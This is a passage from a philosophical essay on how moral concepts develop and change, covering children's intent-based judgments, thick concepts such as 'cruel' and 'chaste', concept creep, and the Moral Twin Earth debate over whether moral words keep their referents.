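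They contrast this with Piaget, whom they read as holding that later moral concepts fully replace earlier ones. But he was more cautious, writing that the processes behind the two moralities of childhood follow one another "without, however, constituting definite stages", and that their consequences can also be found in adults.

This coexistence differs somewhat from the kind that Shtulman and Valcarcel studied. A student who hesitates before denying that fire is matter knows that the old answer is a mistake. People who want a heavier punishment for the unlucky nanny usually don't think they have made a mistake, and many legal systems likewise punish murder more severely than attempted murder. No experiment would show that damage is irrelevant to punishment. So the survival of an old moral judgment is weaker evidence of an outdated concept than the survival of an old physical judgment.

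The constraint hypothesis also has to explain why four-year-olds condemn failed attempts, which do no damage. Cushman and colleagues tentatively suggest that young children react against certain acts, such as pushing someone, as well as against bad outcomes. Such a child will condemn a push that misses, but she will also condemn an accident because its outcome is bad, unless she thinks it matters what the person meant. The evidence for a reaction against acts themselves is mixed. In one study they cite, young children mostly thought it was wrong to hit a person who can't feel hurt, and in another they mostly accepted hitting an animal that likes it.

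### Explanations that leave the concept alone

Other psychologists think children's moral concepts stay largely the same while something else develops, such as their understanding of other minds. Melanie Killen and colleagues (2011) told children about a pupil who threw away a paper bag while tidying up, not knowing that a classmate's cupcake was inside. They also gave the children a false-belief task, in which a child has to predict what a person who doesn't know the facts will do. Children who failed this task were more likely to think the pupil had meant harm. D'Esterre, Rizzo and Killen (2018), in *Unintentional and intentional falsehoods*, found a similar pattern with false claims to resources. Among 122 children aged four to ten, those who better understood the claimants' beliefs were more likely to judge a false claim made by mistake more favourably than a lie.

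A child who thinks the pupil knew about the cupcake has made a factual error, and she might judge exactly as an adult would if she had the facts right. Such errors are probably the best explanation of some of the harshness of three- and four-year-olds. But false-belief tasks also require general skills such as holding back an obvious answer, as *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* points out, so the correlation doesn't show that understanding minds is what matters. Cushman and colleagues add that their two questions make the same demands on a child's understanding of minds, so better understanding can't by itself explain why the answers diverge.

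That reply assumes that a child who had both concepts at four would have shown it. She might have had both but been too unsure of people's intentions to use them differently. But the four-year-olds whose answers were counted had correctly reported what each boy wanted, and most of them condemned failed attempts.

Another explanation is that concern with intent appears in infancy, is hidden in the preschool years by tasks that are hard to process, and reappears later. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, review studies in which even three-year-olds took account of intentions once the questions were easier to process. Infants too seem to dislike characters who try and fail to hinder someone. This explanation resembles Kloos and colleagues' claim that density tasks vary in what they draw attention to. It explains why the reported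 age of the change varies so much between studies, but, like the previous explanation, it has trouble accounting for the widening gap between judgments of naughtiness and punishment.

Children's answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew reused stories from earlier research on accidents and failed attempts. When they asked the original question, whether an act was acceptable, children and adults alike judged almost entirely by the outcome. When they reworded it, four- and five-year-olds gave roughly equal weight to intention and outcome, and slightly older children relied considerably more on intention. Adults understand intentions, so the original question must have been a poor way of asking about them. This is a serious criticism of the earlier research and a lesser one of Cushman and colleagues, who asked different questions and also found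 that four-year-olds weigh both. Because wording affects the results so much, any exact age for the shift from outcome to intention is unreliable.

Nobes and colleagues had earlier proposed that young children condemn accidents because they assume that bad outcomes come from carelessness. They would assume, for example, that a girl who drops a puppy can't have been holding it properly. The child would then have the adult's concept of wrongness and a false belief about how accidents happen, like a child who knows what weight is but thinks that big things are always heavy. In their stories, preschoolers were more lenient when the girl had been holding the puppy securely and it jumped. Cushman and colleagues answer that a puppy that jumps has caused its own fall, so a child who cares only about causes would be lenient too. Since both explanations fit this story, a better test would have a careful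 girl drop a puppy that stays still.

### Rules that a teacher can change

Piaget thought that young children treat all the rules they learn like facts of nature, so that to them having a bath before bed is like the sun shining by day. Research begun by the psychologist Elliot Turiel makes this hard to believe. Turiel distinguished moral rules, such as the one against hitting, from conventional ones, such as what to wear to school. Experimenters ask children whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Children typically say that coming to school in pyjamas would then be fine but that hitting would still be wrong. Judith Smetana reported in 1981 that even three-year-olds distinguish the two kinds of rule.

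If children have a concept of moral wrongness so early, much of their later moral development may consist of learning facts. A child who discovers that peanuts make her friend ill will come to think it wrong to slip him a peanut biscuit. She can make this judgment with the same moral concept she already applies to hitting.

Turiel's distinction doesn't settle the dispute about accidents, however. A three-year-old can know that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says and still want to punish a boy who hit someone by accident. It is also unclear how much of the adult concept she has, since she could pass the test by noticing which acts make people cry. Heiphetz and Young (2013), in *A social cognitive developmental perspective on moral judgment*, conclude that signs of distress can prompt children's moral judgments but aren't necessary for them, which suggests that the early concept is more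 than a response to tears.

### People, dogs and pigs

Children also differ from adults in whom they think it is wrong to harm or neglect. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving people and saving animals. Children often chose several dogs over one person, and many valued one dog's life as much as one human life. They valued pigs less, but most would have saved ten pigs rather than one person. Almost all the adults would have saved one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs.

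These answers don't suggest that the children had a different concept of a dog or a person. Adults may know more about what people lose when they die, which could justify part of the difference. Such knowledge is less likely to explain why children already ranked dogs above pigs, since few five-year-olds have compared their mental lives. Wilks and colleagues think people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals. If so, children and adults differ mainly in how much they value the same creatures.

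### What has to change?

When a child stops blaming the pupil for the lost cupcake because she realizes that he couldn't see into the bag, she has corrected a belief. If she comes to approve of a polite lie but still calls it a lie, she has changed her evaluation of it. Five-year-olds in Vendetti's study already judged polite lies less harshly than lies about misdeeds. Learning to distinguish lies from mistakes does change what a child calls a lie, but she could already have expressed the concept it requires, if only as "saying something that isn't so when you know it isn't".

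The separation of naughtiness from punishment is a better candidate for conceptual change, because one judgment seems to become two that follow different rules. The evidence is weaker than for weight and density, because it comes mainly from one study with two yes-or-no questions. The argument also depends on the answers of four-year-olds, who misunderstood the stories most often.

Suppose a nursery school has a rule that naughty children miss story time. The four-year-olds who heard about Jack and the mirror would often have made him miss it. Most eight-year-olds would let him stay, though some of them would still want him punished for the mirror. They may disapprove of naughtiness as strongly as they did at four, and the rule is worded the same way, but they would no longer apply it to Jack.

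## When a concept such as "cruel" is revised, can its evaluation be separated from its description?

Children can change their minds about who is naughty and still disapprove of naughtiness, partly because "naughty" describes so little. A child can be naughty by hitting someone, by hiding or by refusing to eat. "Cruel" describes more, since nobody is cruel just for being late or untidy. If people revise their ideas about what cruelty involves, it isn't obvious that they will disapprove of what the revised concept describes.

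Bernard Williams called concepts like "cruel" "thick" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. According to Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought that whether a thick concept applies depends on what the world is like, and that when it does apply, someone often has a reason to act. A person who calls a remark cruel has noticed something about it, perhaps that it humiliated a shy man, and has given a reason not to repeat it. In Williams's view, thin concepts such as "wrong" only guide action, so calling an act wrong doesn't reveal whether it was a theft or a broken promise.

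Williams also thought that people can lose thick concepts. He imagined a society whose members use no thin concepts and never ask whether their way of life is good. Once they start asking, he thought, they tend to give up some of their old concepts, along with any knowledge that depended on them. Other philosophers reply that people might keep an old concept but use it differently, for example to criticize others with a word that once expressed praise.

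### McDowell's outsider

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can detach the description in a value-laden concept from the evaluation. Applied to "cruel", his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "cruel" combines a neutral description with disapproval, and that the description fits all cruel acts and no others.
2. Then someone who learned the description could pick out cruel acts, including acts of a kind he had never met, without understanding why anyone objects to cruelty.
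3. Nobody could do this.
4. So "cruel" does not combine a neutral description of that sort with disapproval.

Imagine an outsider who hears people call it cruel to pull the legs off a fly or to mock a boy's stammer. He concludes that cruelty means knowingly causing suffering. Dentists do that, so he adds that the suffering must do the victim no good. But a coach who drops a weak player from the final knowingly makes her miserable and does her no good, and few people would call that cruel. Someone who understands what is objectionable about cruelty can usually tell that the coach's decision is different, while the outsider has to be corrected again.

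This is persuasive, but it relies on what we find plausible, and an outsider who was corrected often enough might do better than McDowell expected. Cruel acts might also share some unidentified neutral feature, just as people in 1750 could sort water from gin without knowing what all water had in common. To rule this out, McDowell's supporters need a stronger claim, called shapelessness, that cruel acts resemble one another only in ways that we have to describe in evaluative terms. Nobody has listed the features of cruelty in neutral terms, but that is weak evidence that no such list exists.

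### Taking the concept apart

Philosophers who think that evaluation can be separated from description disagree about how the two fit together. In 1952, R. M. Hare drew much the same distinction as Williams, calling words such as "cruel" secondarily evaluative. He thought that the description is the firmer part of their meaning and that approval or disapproval is added to it. Simon Blackburn stresses how much the attitude varies. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. He also thinks that we need the separation to criticize other people's concepts. When men call grown women "cute", he says, they are admiring an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and we can object to the admiration only if we can distinguish it from the appearance.

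Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) accept more of McDowell's argument. They suggest that a distribution is just if it is good and has certain features, which the word "just" doesn't specify, that make any distribution good. On this analysis, a cruel act would be one that is bad because of some feature to do with making others suffer. The outsider can learn that cruelty concerns suffering, but he can't tell which features count until he knows which ones the insiders think are bad. Elstein and Hurka can therefore agree that he will misapply the word, and still analyze the concept into a description and a thin evaluation. McDowell's argument refutes only the view that the description alone settles which acts are cruel.

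The descriptions of some concepts must include a second evaluation. Elstein and Hurka hold that a courageous act involves accepting harm, or a risk of it, for goods greater than that harm. Someone who thinks a cause is worthless will therefore not consider it courageous to die for it.

Väyrynen denies that the evaluation is part of the meaning. He thinks a person who calls a show lewd is mainly asserting that it is sexually explicit in a certain way. The disapproval stays in the background, because everyone knows that people who use the word generally disapprove of such things, and it becomes the focus only when somebody objects. "Athletic" works similarly, since it often sounds like praise, although few people would say that praise is part of its meaning.

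None of these philosophers set out to predict what happens when people revise a concept, but their accounts have different implications.

| Account | People begin to call new kinds of act "cruel" | People stop disapproving of what they called "cruel" |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell and Williams | The disapproval guides the change, so it covers the new acts. | People lose their grip on the concept and tend to drop it. |
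| Hare and Blackburn | People may or may not disapprove of the new acts. | The word goes on describing the same acts. |
| Elstein and Hurka | The new acts count as cruel only if people think them bad. | Strictly speaking, nothing is cruel any more. |
| Väyrynen | The disapproval covers the new acts if speakers generally expect it to. | The word goes on describing the same acts, and the expectation fades. |

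### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

One way to test whether something is part of a word's meaning is to see whether a speaker can deny it without contradiction. Someone who says that Zoe ate some of the cookies suggests that she left a few, but can add without contradiction that she may have eaten them all. Someone who calls a thing a couch can't add that it may not be furniture.

Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, applied this test to six positive and six negative thick words. They recruited 868 English speakers online and analyzed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round. Each participant read several statements of one type and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The table gives an example and the average rating for each type.

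| The speaker says | She adds that she isn't saying | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| This is a couch. | that it is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |
| Amy's behaviour was rude. | anything negative about it | 7.29 |
| Amy's behaviour was friendly. | anything positive about it | 5.98 |
| Zoe ate some of the cookies. | that she left any | 3.04 |
| This chocolate is good value. | that we should buy it | 2.70 |

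The results were similar when the words described Amy's character, with averages of 7.21 for negative words and 6.22 for positive ones. So disapproval was about as hard to take back as the claim that a couch is furniture, while approval was somewhat easier. Every negative word scored higher than its positive counterpart. When the words described behaviour, "cruel" had the highest average (8.05) and "honest" the lowest (5.12), almost exactly the middle of the scale.

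Willemsen and Reuter offer two explanations for this gap. The first is that people can easily think of someone who is too honest but struggle to think of someone whose cruelty is a good thing. This fits their finding that people took longer to judge the positive words, as though they were searching for exceptions. It fits less well with the ratings for character, because an honest disposition is rarely a fault. The second is that insults do more damage than praise, so listeners are less willing to let a speaker withdraw an insult. If so, the ratings for negative words partly measure disapproval of the speaker.

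Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, propose that positive words have two uses, one of which carries little or no praise. For example, a person can call a colleague friendly and convincingly claim to be neutral about him. This doesn't seem to depend only on how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. *Thickness is more than affective valence* compares thick words in English, Dutch and Italian with equally pleasant or unpleasant descriptive words, and concludes that thickness involves more than pleasantness or unpleasantness.

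The results count against the view that calling Amy rude merely hints at disapproval, as the remark about cookies hints at leftovers. Väyrynen doesn't hold that view, and he objects that the test is too blunt to show that the evaluation is part of the meaning. People also balk at "I regret joining the party, and I never joined", although the speaker takes her joining for granted rather than asserting it. He suggests less direct denials, such as complaining that this year's carnival wasn't lewd enough, or saying that whether or not Isolde is chaste, she is no better for her sexual restraint. If speakers accept such sentences, the evaluation is less firmly fixed than the experiment suggests. Willemsen and Reuter did not test sentences of this kind. They also left out words about religion and sexual morality, because many people reject the values that go with them, but Väyrynen's view is most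 plausible for those words.

Other words have two sets of criteria, and a person can meet one without the other. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman discussed such "dual character" concepts, including "scientist", in 2013. Someone who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but if she cares only about the money, people may say that she isn't really an artist. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, find that "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective such as "courageous".

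An arts council could therefore change its test for who counts as a professional artist without changing anyone's idea of a true artist. "Cruel" has no second set of criteria like this, since nobody says that a man is cruel in one sense but not truly cruel because he isn't committed to cruelty. However, it is unclear whether "artist" is one concept with two sides or a word with two meanings, like "bank". If it has two meanings, a change in one of them doesn't show how evaluation and description are connected within a single concept.

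### "Chaste" loses its praise, and "discrimination" gains its blame

"Chaste" is close to a natural experiment, because for many speakers the approval has faded while the description has hardly changed. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) doubts that the shift from values of chastity and fidelity to values of sexual freedom, influenced by the contraceptive pill among other things, happened uniformly across society. He argues that many evangelicals and African Americans in the United States went through different changes. As a result, people who admire chastity and people who don't live side by side and use the same word.

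People who accept the old sexual morality and people who reject it can usually agree about whom "chaste" describes. This favours Hare and Väyrynen, and it is awkward for Elstein and Hurka. If "chaste" means that a person is good because of some form of sexual restraint, and no form of restraint makes anyone good, then nobody has ever been chaste, just as nothing has ever been phlogiston. Most people who reject the old sexual morality would say instead that some people are chaste and that it doesn't matter.

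Many people who object to the values that "chaste" conveys would prefer not to use the word, even to ask whether Isolde is chaste or to say that she isn't. A question doesn't assert anything, so the word must convey approval in some way other than through what the speaker claims. Väyrynen takes this reluctance as evidence for his account. Another explanation is that saying someone isn't chaste tends to suggest that she is unchaste, which is an insult.

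McDowell could reply that people who now reject chastity can easily apply the word "chaste" because they grew up among people who admired chastity, or have read enough novels to imagine doing so. Someone who had learned only that the word has to do with avoiding sex would go wrong about a faithful wife, whom Christian tradition calls chaste. He would have even more trouble with a new case, such as a man who sends flirtatious messages to strangers he will never meet. His difficulty would show that people need to understand the old evaluation to apply the word, but not that they need to share it. Williams's claim that people who step back from a practice tend to lose its concepts doesn't show that they need to share it either. Those who rejected chastity have mostly stopped using the word, but they still could.

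"Discrimination" changed in the opposite direction. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongful discrimination*, searched a collection of American texts for the adjectives that writers put before the word. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the most common were positive, such as "nice", "just" and "careful". An 1846 review praised the "nice discrimination" with which Dr. Palfrey had summed up a preacher's qualities. From the 1860s "unjust" and "unfair" took over, and by the 1930s these were declining, while "racial discrimination" became the standard phrase. Willemsen and colleagues infer that writers no longer needed to add "unjust" because "discrimination" had come to express injustice by itself.

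"Discrimination" is a good example of a word that came to express blame, but what it describes changed too. Dr. Palfrey's discrimination was a skill in telling things apart, while racial discrimination is a way of treating people. The older meaning survives in phrases such as "a discriminating reader", so the record may partly show one meaning displacing another. Writers may also have dropped "unjust" because they were naming a subject, not judging it.

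Willemsen and colleagues also ran the cancellation test. In the larger of their two experiments, with 1,256 participants, the claim that a policy or someone's behaviour is discriminatory but not morally wrong got an average contradiction rating of 6.00 out of 9. The average was 2.46 for "selective" and 7.23 for "racist", "sexist" and "homophobic" as a group. They conclude that the descriptive use of "discriminatory" is "a thing of the past". That seems too strong, because the average for "discriminatory" was only one point above the midpoint and the answers varied a great deal, so a fair number of people must have seen little contradiction. In the smaller experiment, the average for behaviour was 5.05.

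In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on which evaluation the speaker denied. For "unfair", "disrespectful" and "offensive", the average was 6.94 when the speaker denied saying anything negative, but only 3.81 when she said that the act wasn't morally wrong. People evidently think an offensive joke is bad in some way without being sure that it is immoral.

### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) found that psychologists' concepts of "abuse", "bullying", "trauma", "mental disorder", "addiction" and "prejudice" had all expanded, horizontally to new kinds of case and vertically to milder ones. The name "concept creep" is a little disapproving. McBain (2022), in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*, reports that Haslam didn't expect the argument that followed.

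"Bullying" shows both kinds of expansion. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* reports that in the 1970s the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. It then expanded horizontally to include adults at work, shunning and online messages. It expanded vertically when psychologists began to include acts that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted an equal or a superior. "Racism" expanded similarly. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* cites the sociologists Miles and Brown, who say that after the Second World War the word mainly referred to a belief that some races are naturally superior. It later came to cover processes that keep a subordinate group excluded, whether or not anyone intends this.

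These changes are the opposite of what Cushman and colleagues found in children, who rely more on intent as they get older when judging whether someone was naughty. If bullying no longer requires intent, the old condemnation of the bully doesn't easily extend to someone who hurt a colleague without realizing it. People may condemn him anyway, or condemn what happened without blaming him.

Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, tested whether people condemn a harm less as its concept broadens. In five studies, 1,819 Americans learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through severe examples, marginal examples or a mixture. In every study, those who saw marginal examples judged the harm less serious than those who saw severe ones.

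This is what we would expect if people judged only the examples in front of them, so it doesn't show that the word has lost any force. The mixture is a better test, because a widened concept still includes the severe cases. If people rate severe bullying at 8 for seriousness and marginal bullying at 4, and they average what they have seen, they should rate an equal mixture at 6. Dakin and colleagues predicted that marginal examples would pull the rating below this average, but the studies did not consistently find this effect. A widened concept does seem less serious on average, but the evidence that it makes people take severe bullying less seriously is weak.

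Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, separately measure how positive a word is, how widely it applies and how intense it is, each of which can rise or fall. "Knight" and "knave" both once meant a boy servant, but "knight" became a term of praise and "knave" an insult. Researchers measure a word's intensity by how emotionally arousing people find the words that appear near it, so if "trauma" had come to cover milder events, it should appear among calmer words. Baes and colleagues report that "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" have broadened in academic psychology, but that studies of intensity gave mixed results for "trauma", "grief", "stress", "anxiety" and "depression". Most of these words name kinds of suffering rather than wrongdoing,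 so the results are only indirect evidence about condemnation.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes the hypothesis that people who come to see an unpleasant experience as a symptom of illness find it more severe. The word would then keep its seriousness when applied to new cases. If the same holds for bullying, a rude email would seem worse once someone had called it bullying. People who show broader concepts of harm on the scale that McGrath and Haslam devised in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* also tend to be somewhat more concerned about others. This may be because people who care a great deal about harm are quicker to recognize it in mild cases.

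The accounts of thick concepts mostly address whether an evaluation is present and whether it is positive or negative. By that standard, "bullying" has widened without changing its evaluation, since nobody has begun to use it as praise. McDowell, Elstein and Hurka would expect this, and Väyrynen can explain it too. But the accounts don't predict how strong the disapproval will be, which matters when a rule uses the word. Suppose a company wrote in the 1980s that it would dismiss anyone who bullied a colleague. A manager who once forgets to invite someone to a meeting may now count as a bully, and his colleagues may agree that he did something bad, but they probably won't think he should lose his job. Unless the company restores the old definition or adds a lighter penalty, it has to choose between dismissing him and ignoring its own rule.

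## Do moral words keep their referents when moral beliefs change?

Unlike a company's term "bullying", "good" has no old definition that anyone could restore. Suppose a merchant in 1850 leaves money for an orphanage and instructs the trustees to do whatever is good for the children. He believes that hard work, cold baths and obedience are good for them. A century later, his trustees provide affection, play and schooling because they believe children need these things. If "good" refers only to what the merchant had in mind, the trustees are ignoring his instructions. If it refers to something he partly misunderstood, they are following his instructions better than he could have.

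The second reading resembles the causal theory's account of "water", which allows that chemists could discover they had been wrong about the stuff they were talking about. Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, extended that theory to moral words.

### Goodness as something to discover

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) pays less attention to how a word was introduced than to how people keep learning as they use it. Roughly, he holds that a term refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These processes include ways of recognizing clear cases, the passing on of true beliefs, and deference to experts. When they are at work, Boyd says, the property regulates the use of the term. He thinks H₂O regulates "water" in this way and goodness regulates "good".

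Boyd thinks goodness is rather like health. No single feature makes a person healthy, but sound sleep, a good appetite and physical strength tend to occur together because each helps maintain the others. Physicians can discover which features belong to the cluster, though in some borderline cases the question of whether a person is healthy has no answer. Boyd proposes a similar cluster of human goods, which probably includes friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation these goods support one another, and customs such as mutual respect, democracy and education help keep them together. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever unites them.

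Boyd treats what belongs in the cluster as a question for research, and he counts political history as part of that research. He suggests that people could not have understood what democracy contributes to human well-being before the first limited democracies existed. On this view, the merchant and his trustees have different theories of the same thing, and the trustees' theory is probably nearer the truth.

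Boyd considers the objection that most people have thought goodness is whatever God wills, which on his account is a large mistake. He replies that biologists before Darwin thought God had designed every species, but their word "species" still referred to species. He says the same of Newton's followers and "mass", which is a weaker example because on Field's account "mass" never referred determinately to one quantity.

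A second objection is that something other than human well-being often regulates moral talk. When sixteenth-century writers defended the divine right of kings, the interest of kings shaped their use of "right". Boyd accepts this but argues that the doctrine was useful to kings only because people already connected rights with the satisfaction of ordinary needs, much as a forged banknote depends on genuine ones. This seems a good answer for one corrupt use of a word, but it leaves open how many such uses it would take to change the word's referent.

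### The ferryman on two planets

In 1991 Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons invented Moral Twin Earth to show that Boyd's theory misdescribes moral disagreement. Their 1996 paper, *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, presents a version with Martians. In both versions they grant their opponents, without believing it, that a single property regulates all human uses of a moral word. Suppose this property depends on the consequences of actions. Moral Twin Earth is like Earth, and its people also use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, persons and institutions, but a different property regulates their words, one that depends on duties.

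A ferryman who has promised to take one passenger across a river at noon could instead take two strangers whose errands are just as urgent. An Earthling says that taking the strangers would be right, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. According to the causal theory, the Earthling's "right" refers to the property that depends on consequences, and the Twin Earthling's "right" refers to the one that depends on duties. Both statements are then true, and the two speakers don't actually disagree.

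Horgan and Timmons call this conceptual relativism and compare it with Kuhn's incommensurability, because neither word translates the other. The result is awkward for Boyd, who wanted people with very different moral theories to be able to disagree about the same thing. Horgan and Timmons think the speakers obviously do disagree, since if the two peoples met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

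For "water", the intuition is the opposite. When travellers from Earth learn that the lakes of Putnam's Twin Earth contain XYZ, they report that "water" means something else there. If an Earthling and a Twin argue over whether a glass contains water, they can test it, give the two liquids different names and stop arguing. New names don't end the argument about the ferryman, because even if the two sides agree to say "right-by-consequences" and "right-by-duty", and agree which act each term describes, he still has to decide whom to take.

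Horgan and Timmons suspect that real people differ in the same way. They quote Putnam's account of a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally impermissible. Both men had thought hard about their principles, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated the two men's moral words, the causal theory would imply that they never disagreed about welfare.

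This example is weaker than the imaginary one because Boyd's definition concerns how a community uses a word, and Putnam and Nozick belonged to the same community. One eccentric chemist doesn't change what "acid" refers to. The example is a problem for Boyd only if whole communities would still disagree after full reflection, which Horgan and Timmons think is likely.

### Could both planets be talking about one thing?

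Some defenders of the causal theory reply that, properly understood, it gives both planets' words the same referent, or at least doesn't give them different ones. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) argues that the objection never applied to Boyd, because critics overlook a condition in his definition. For "right" to refer to a property, the property must cause people to use the word, and what they say must also tend to become true of that property, so the Twins' moral reasoning has to be a way of finding out about it. The original story does leave this out. But Horgan and Timmons could add that each people's reasoning leads it towards the truth about its own property, and then the two words seem to refer to different properties again.

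Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson appeal instead to reference magnetism, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Everything people have called green also fits the philosophers' invented word "grue". If "green" still refers to green, one explanation is that some properties are easier to refer to than others, and a word refers to an easier property even when a stranger one fits its use as well or slightly better. Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, describes the hope that some moral property is special enough for the moral words of both planets to refer to it.

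Dunaway and McPherson want one theory of reference to explain both why "right" is stable and why "water" is not. Magnetism, the view that some properties are easier to refer to than others, might do this. H₂O and XYZ are about equally easy to refer to, so a people's word "water" refers to whichever one is in their lakes. If only one property near the meaning of "right" is easy to refer to, two peoples can use the word differently and still refer to that property.

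It is hard to see what would make a moral property special in this way. Electric charge plausibly is special because it appears in the laws of physics, but Boyd's goodness is a loose cluster of properties without sharp boundaries, so it is unlikely to attract reference. The reply also implies that people on at least one of the planets are wrong about the ferryman and would stay wrong however well they reasoned. That conflicts with Boyd's account, on which a word refers to what its users tend to learn about.

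A third group looks to ethics for the answer. In *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes that people don't defer to scientists about moral words as they do about "water". They revise their views of what is good when they revise their moral theory. He suggests that moral words refer to kinds that matter from a moral point of view, whether or not science uses those kinds to explain anything.

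Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, also relies on moral assumptions, which he combines with radical interpretation, the idea that the most reasonable interpretation of people determines what their words mean. Suppose both peoples avoid what they call "wrong" and blame those who do it. An interpreter will then take both words to refer to whatever it is reasonable to avoid and blame, which is wrongness. The reply is attractive, but it means nobody can settle what either word refers to without first doing some ethics. Chemists, by contrast, could find out what "water" referred to without making value judgments about water.

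### Are the intuitions evidence?

All these replies are attempts to accommodate the intuition that the two peoples disagree. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the intuition is no evidence about what moral words mean. Putnam asked English speakers whether their own word "water" applies to an imaginary liquid. Horgan and Timmons ask them whether one of their moral words means the same as a word in a language that nobody speaks. People can know how to use a word without being able to make that second kind of judgment. For example, a person can talk well about elms without knowing what would make some foreign word a translation of "elm".

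Dowell supports this with evidence from how children learn to talk. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school and learns many of them from a single encounter. A blind child who has met water only in bathtubs and cups, and knows it by feel and taste, can still ask for it. Children also learn moral words early. If using "wrong" properly required knowing which foreign words it translates, small children would need the skills of a linguist studying an unknown language.

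Horgan and Timmons treat intuitions about meaning as fallible but often strong evidence, like speakers' judgments about which sentences are grammatical. Dowell's argument exposes a gap in this comparison, since linguists ask people about the grammar of their own language. Her argument is less effective against the ferryman's problem, because someone with no opinion about whether the two words have the same meaning can still see that the speakers are recommending different passengers. Dowell explicitly limits the dispute to disagreement about what is true, so she can accept that the speakers disagree about what to do. But then the causal theory leaves out what many people would consider the most important part of moral argument.

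Experiments on ordinary people's views of morality bear only indirectly on whether moral words keep their referents, because they don't test judgments about speakers whose words refer to different properties. Beebe, in *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, reports that Goodwin and Darley (2008) found that people regard ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, with considerable variation between people and between issues. Using a new design, Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, found that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. If people think this, they might say that an Earthling and a Twin disagree without thinking that either is mistaken. The intuition that the two disagree would then be a poor guide to whether their words share a referent.

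### Words that tell people what to do

The ferryman example suggests that the two peoples' words have in common their use in deciding how to act. Hare had already made this point in 1952 with a story about a missionary among cannibals. The islanders apply the word that his grammar book translates as "good" to people who collect many scalps, and he applies it to the meek and gentle. Hare thought that they understand each other, because both use the word to commend people, but disagree about whom to commend.

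Horgan and Timmons consider whether the causal theorist could similarly identify moral words by truisms that both planets accept, such as that nobody ought to do what is wrong. Both peoples would then have the same concept. But the truisms fit the duties and the consequences equally well, so they don't pick out one property as its referent.

Ralph Wedgwood thinks the practical role of "better" also determines what it refers to. On his view, someone who judges one action better than another is committed to preferring it, and "better" refers to whatever relation makes such preferences correct. If so, people on both planets refer to the same relation because they use the word in the same way, and at least one group is wrong about the ferryman. This preserves disagreement about what is true, but only if one relation makes preferences correct for everybody, which Hare would not have accepted.

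These views have trouble with people who call an act wrong and don't care. Boyd lists the opposite difficulty as a challenge to his own position. If "good" works like "water", a perfectly rational being could know which acts are good and be no more moved than by knowing which liquids are water. Most people know someone who is like this about some subject, so it must be possible. But if a whole people called things "good" and never chose, praised or recommended them for that reason, the missionary would start to doubt that his grammar book had translated the word correctly.

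People can go on applying "chaste" after they stop admiring chastity, but "good" has too little descriptive content to survive the loss of its approval in the same way. So practical role probably identifies thin words such as "good" better than causal history does, while causal history works better for words such as "healthy", which people can use to learn about a property whether or not they value it. "Harm" seems to fall between the two.

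### Which part of the will survives?

If causal history fixes what "good" refers to, the word in the merchant's will keeps its referent through any change of theory, so long as people go on learning about the same cluster of goods. But the trustees might stop caring about what the will asks. Trustees in 2050 could understand it, know better than anyone before them what is good for orphans, and still spend the money on a racecourse. Persuading them would require appealing to some other value, such as respect for the wishes of the dead.

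If practical role identifies the concept, the danger is instead that what the trustees call good may change over generations until it has nothing in common with affection, play or schooling. They will always try to do what they call good, because otherwise they wouldn't be using that concept. The instruction would therefore still motivate them, but they would spend the money on something else. If Wedgwood is right that the role also fixes the referent, however, they could drift only by making mistakes.

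The choice between the causal theory and Hare's account affects how we understand a trustee from Moral Twin Earth. He reads the merchant's will, takes "good" to refer to the property that regulates his own use of the word, and makes the children keep promises that benefit nobody. According to the causal theory, he has mistranslated the will and could correct himself with a better dictionary. According to Hare, a dictionary won't help, because the trustee has understood the will and disagrees with the merchant about children.

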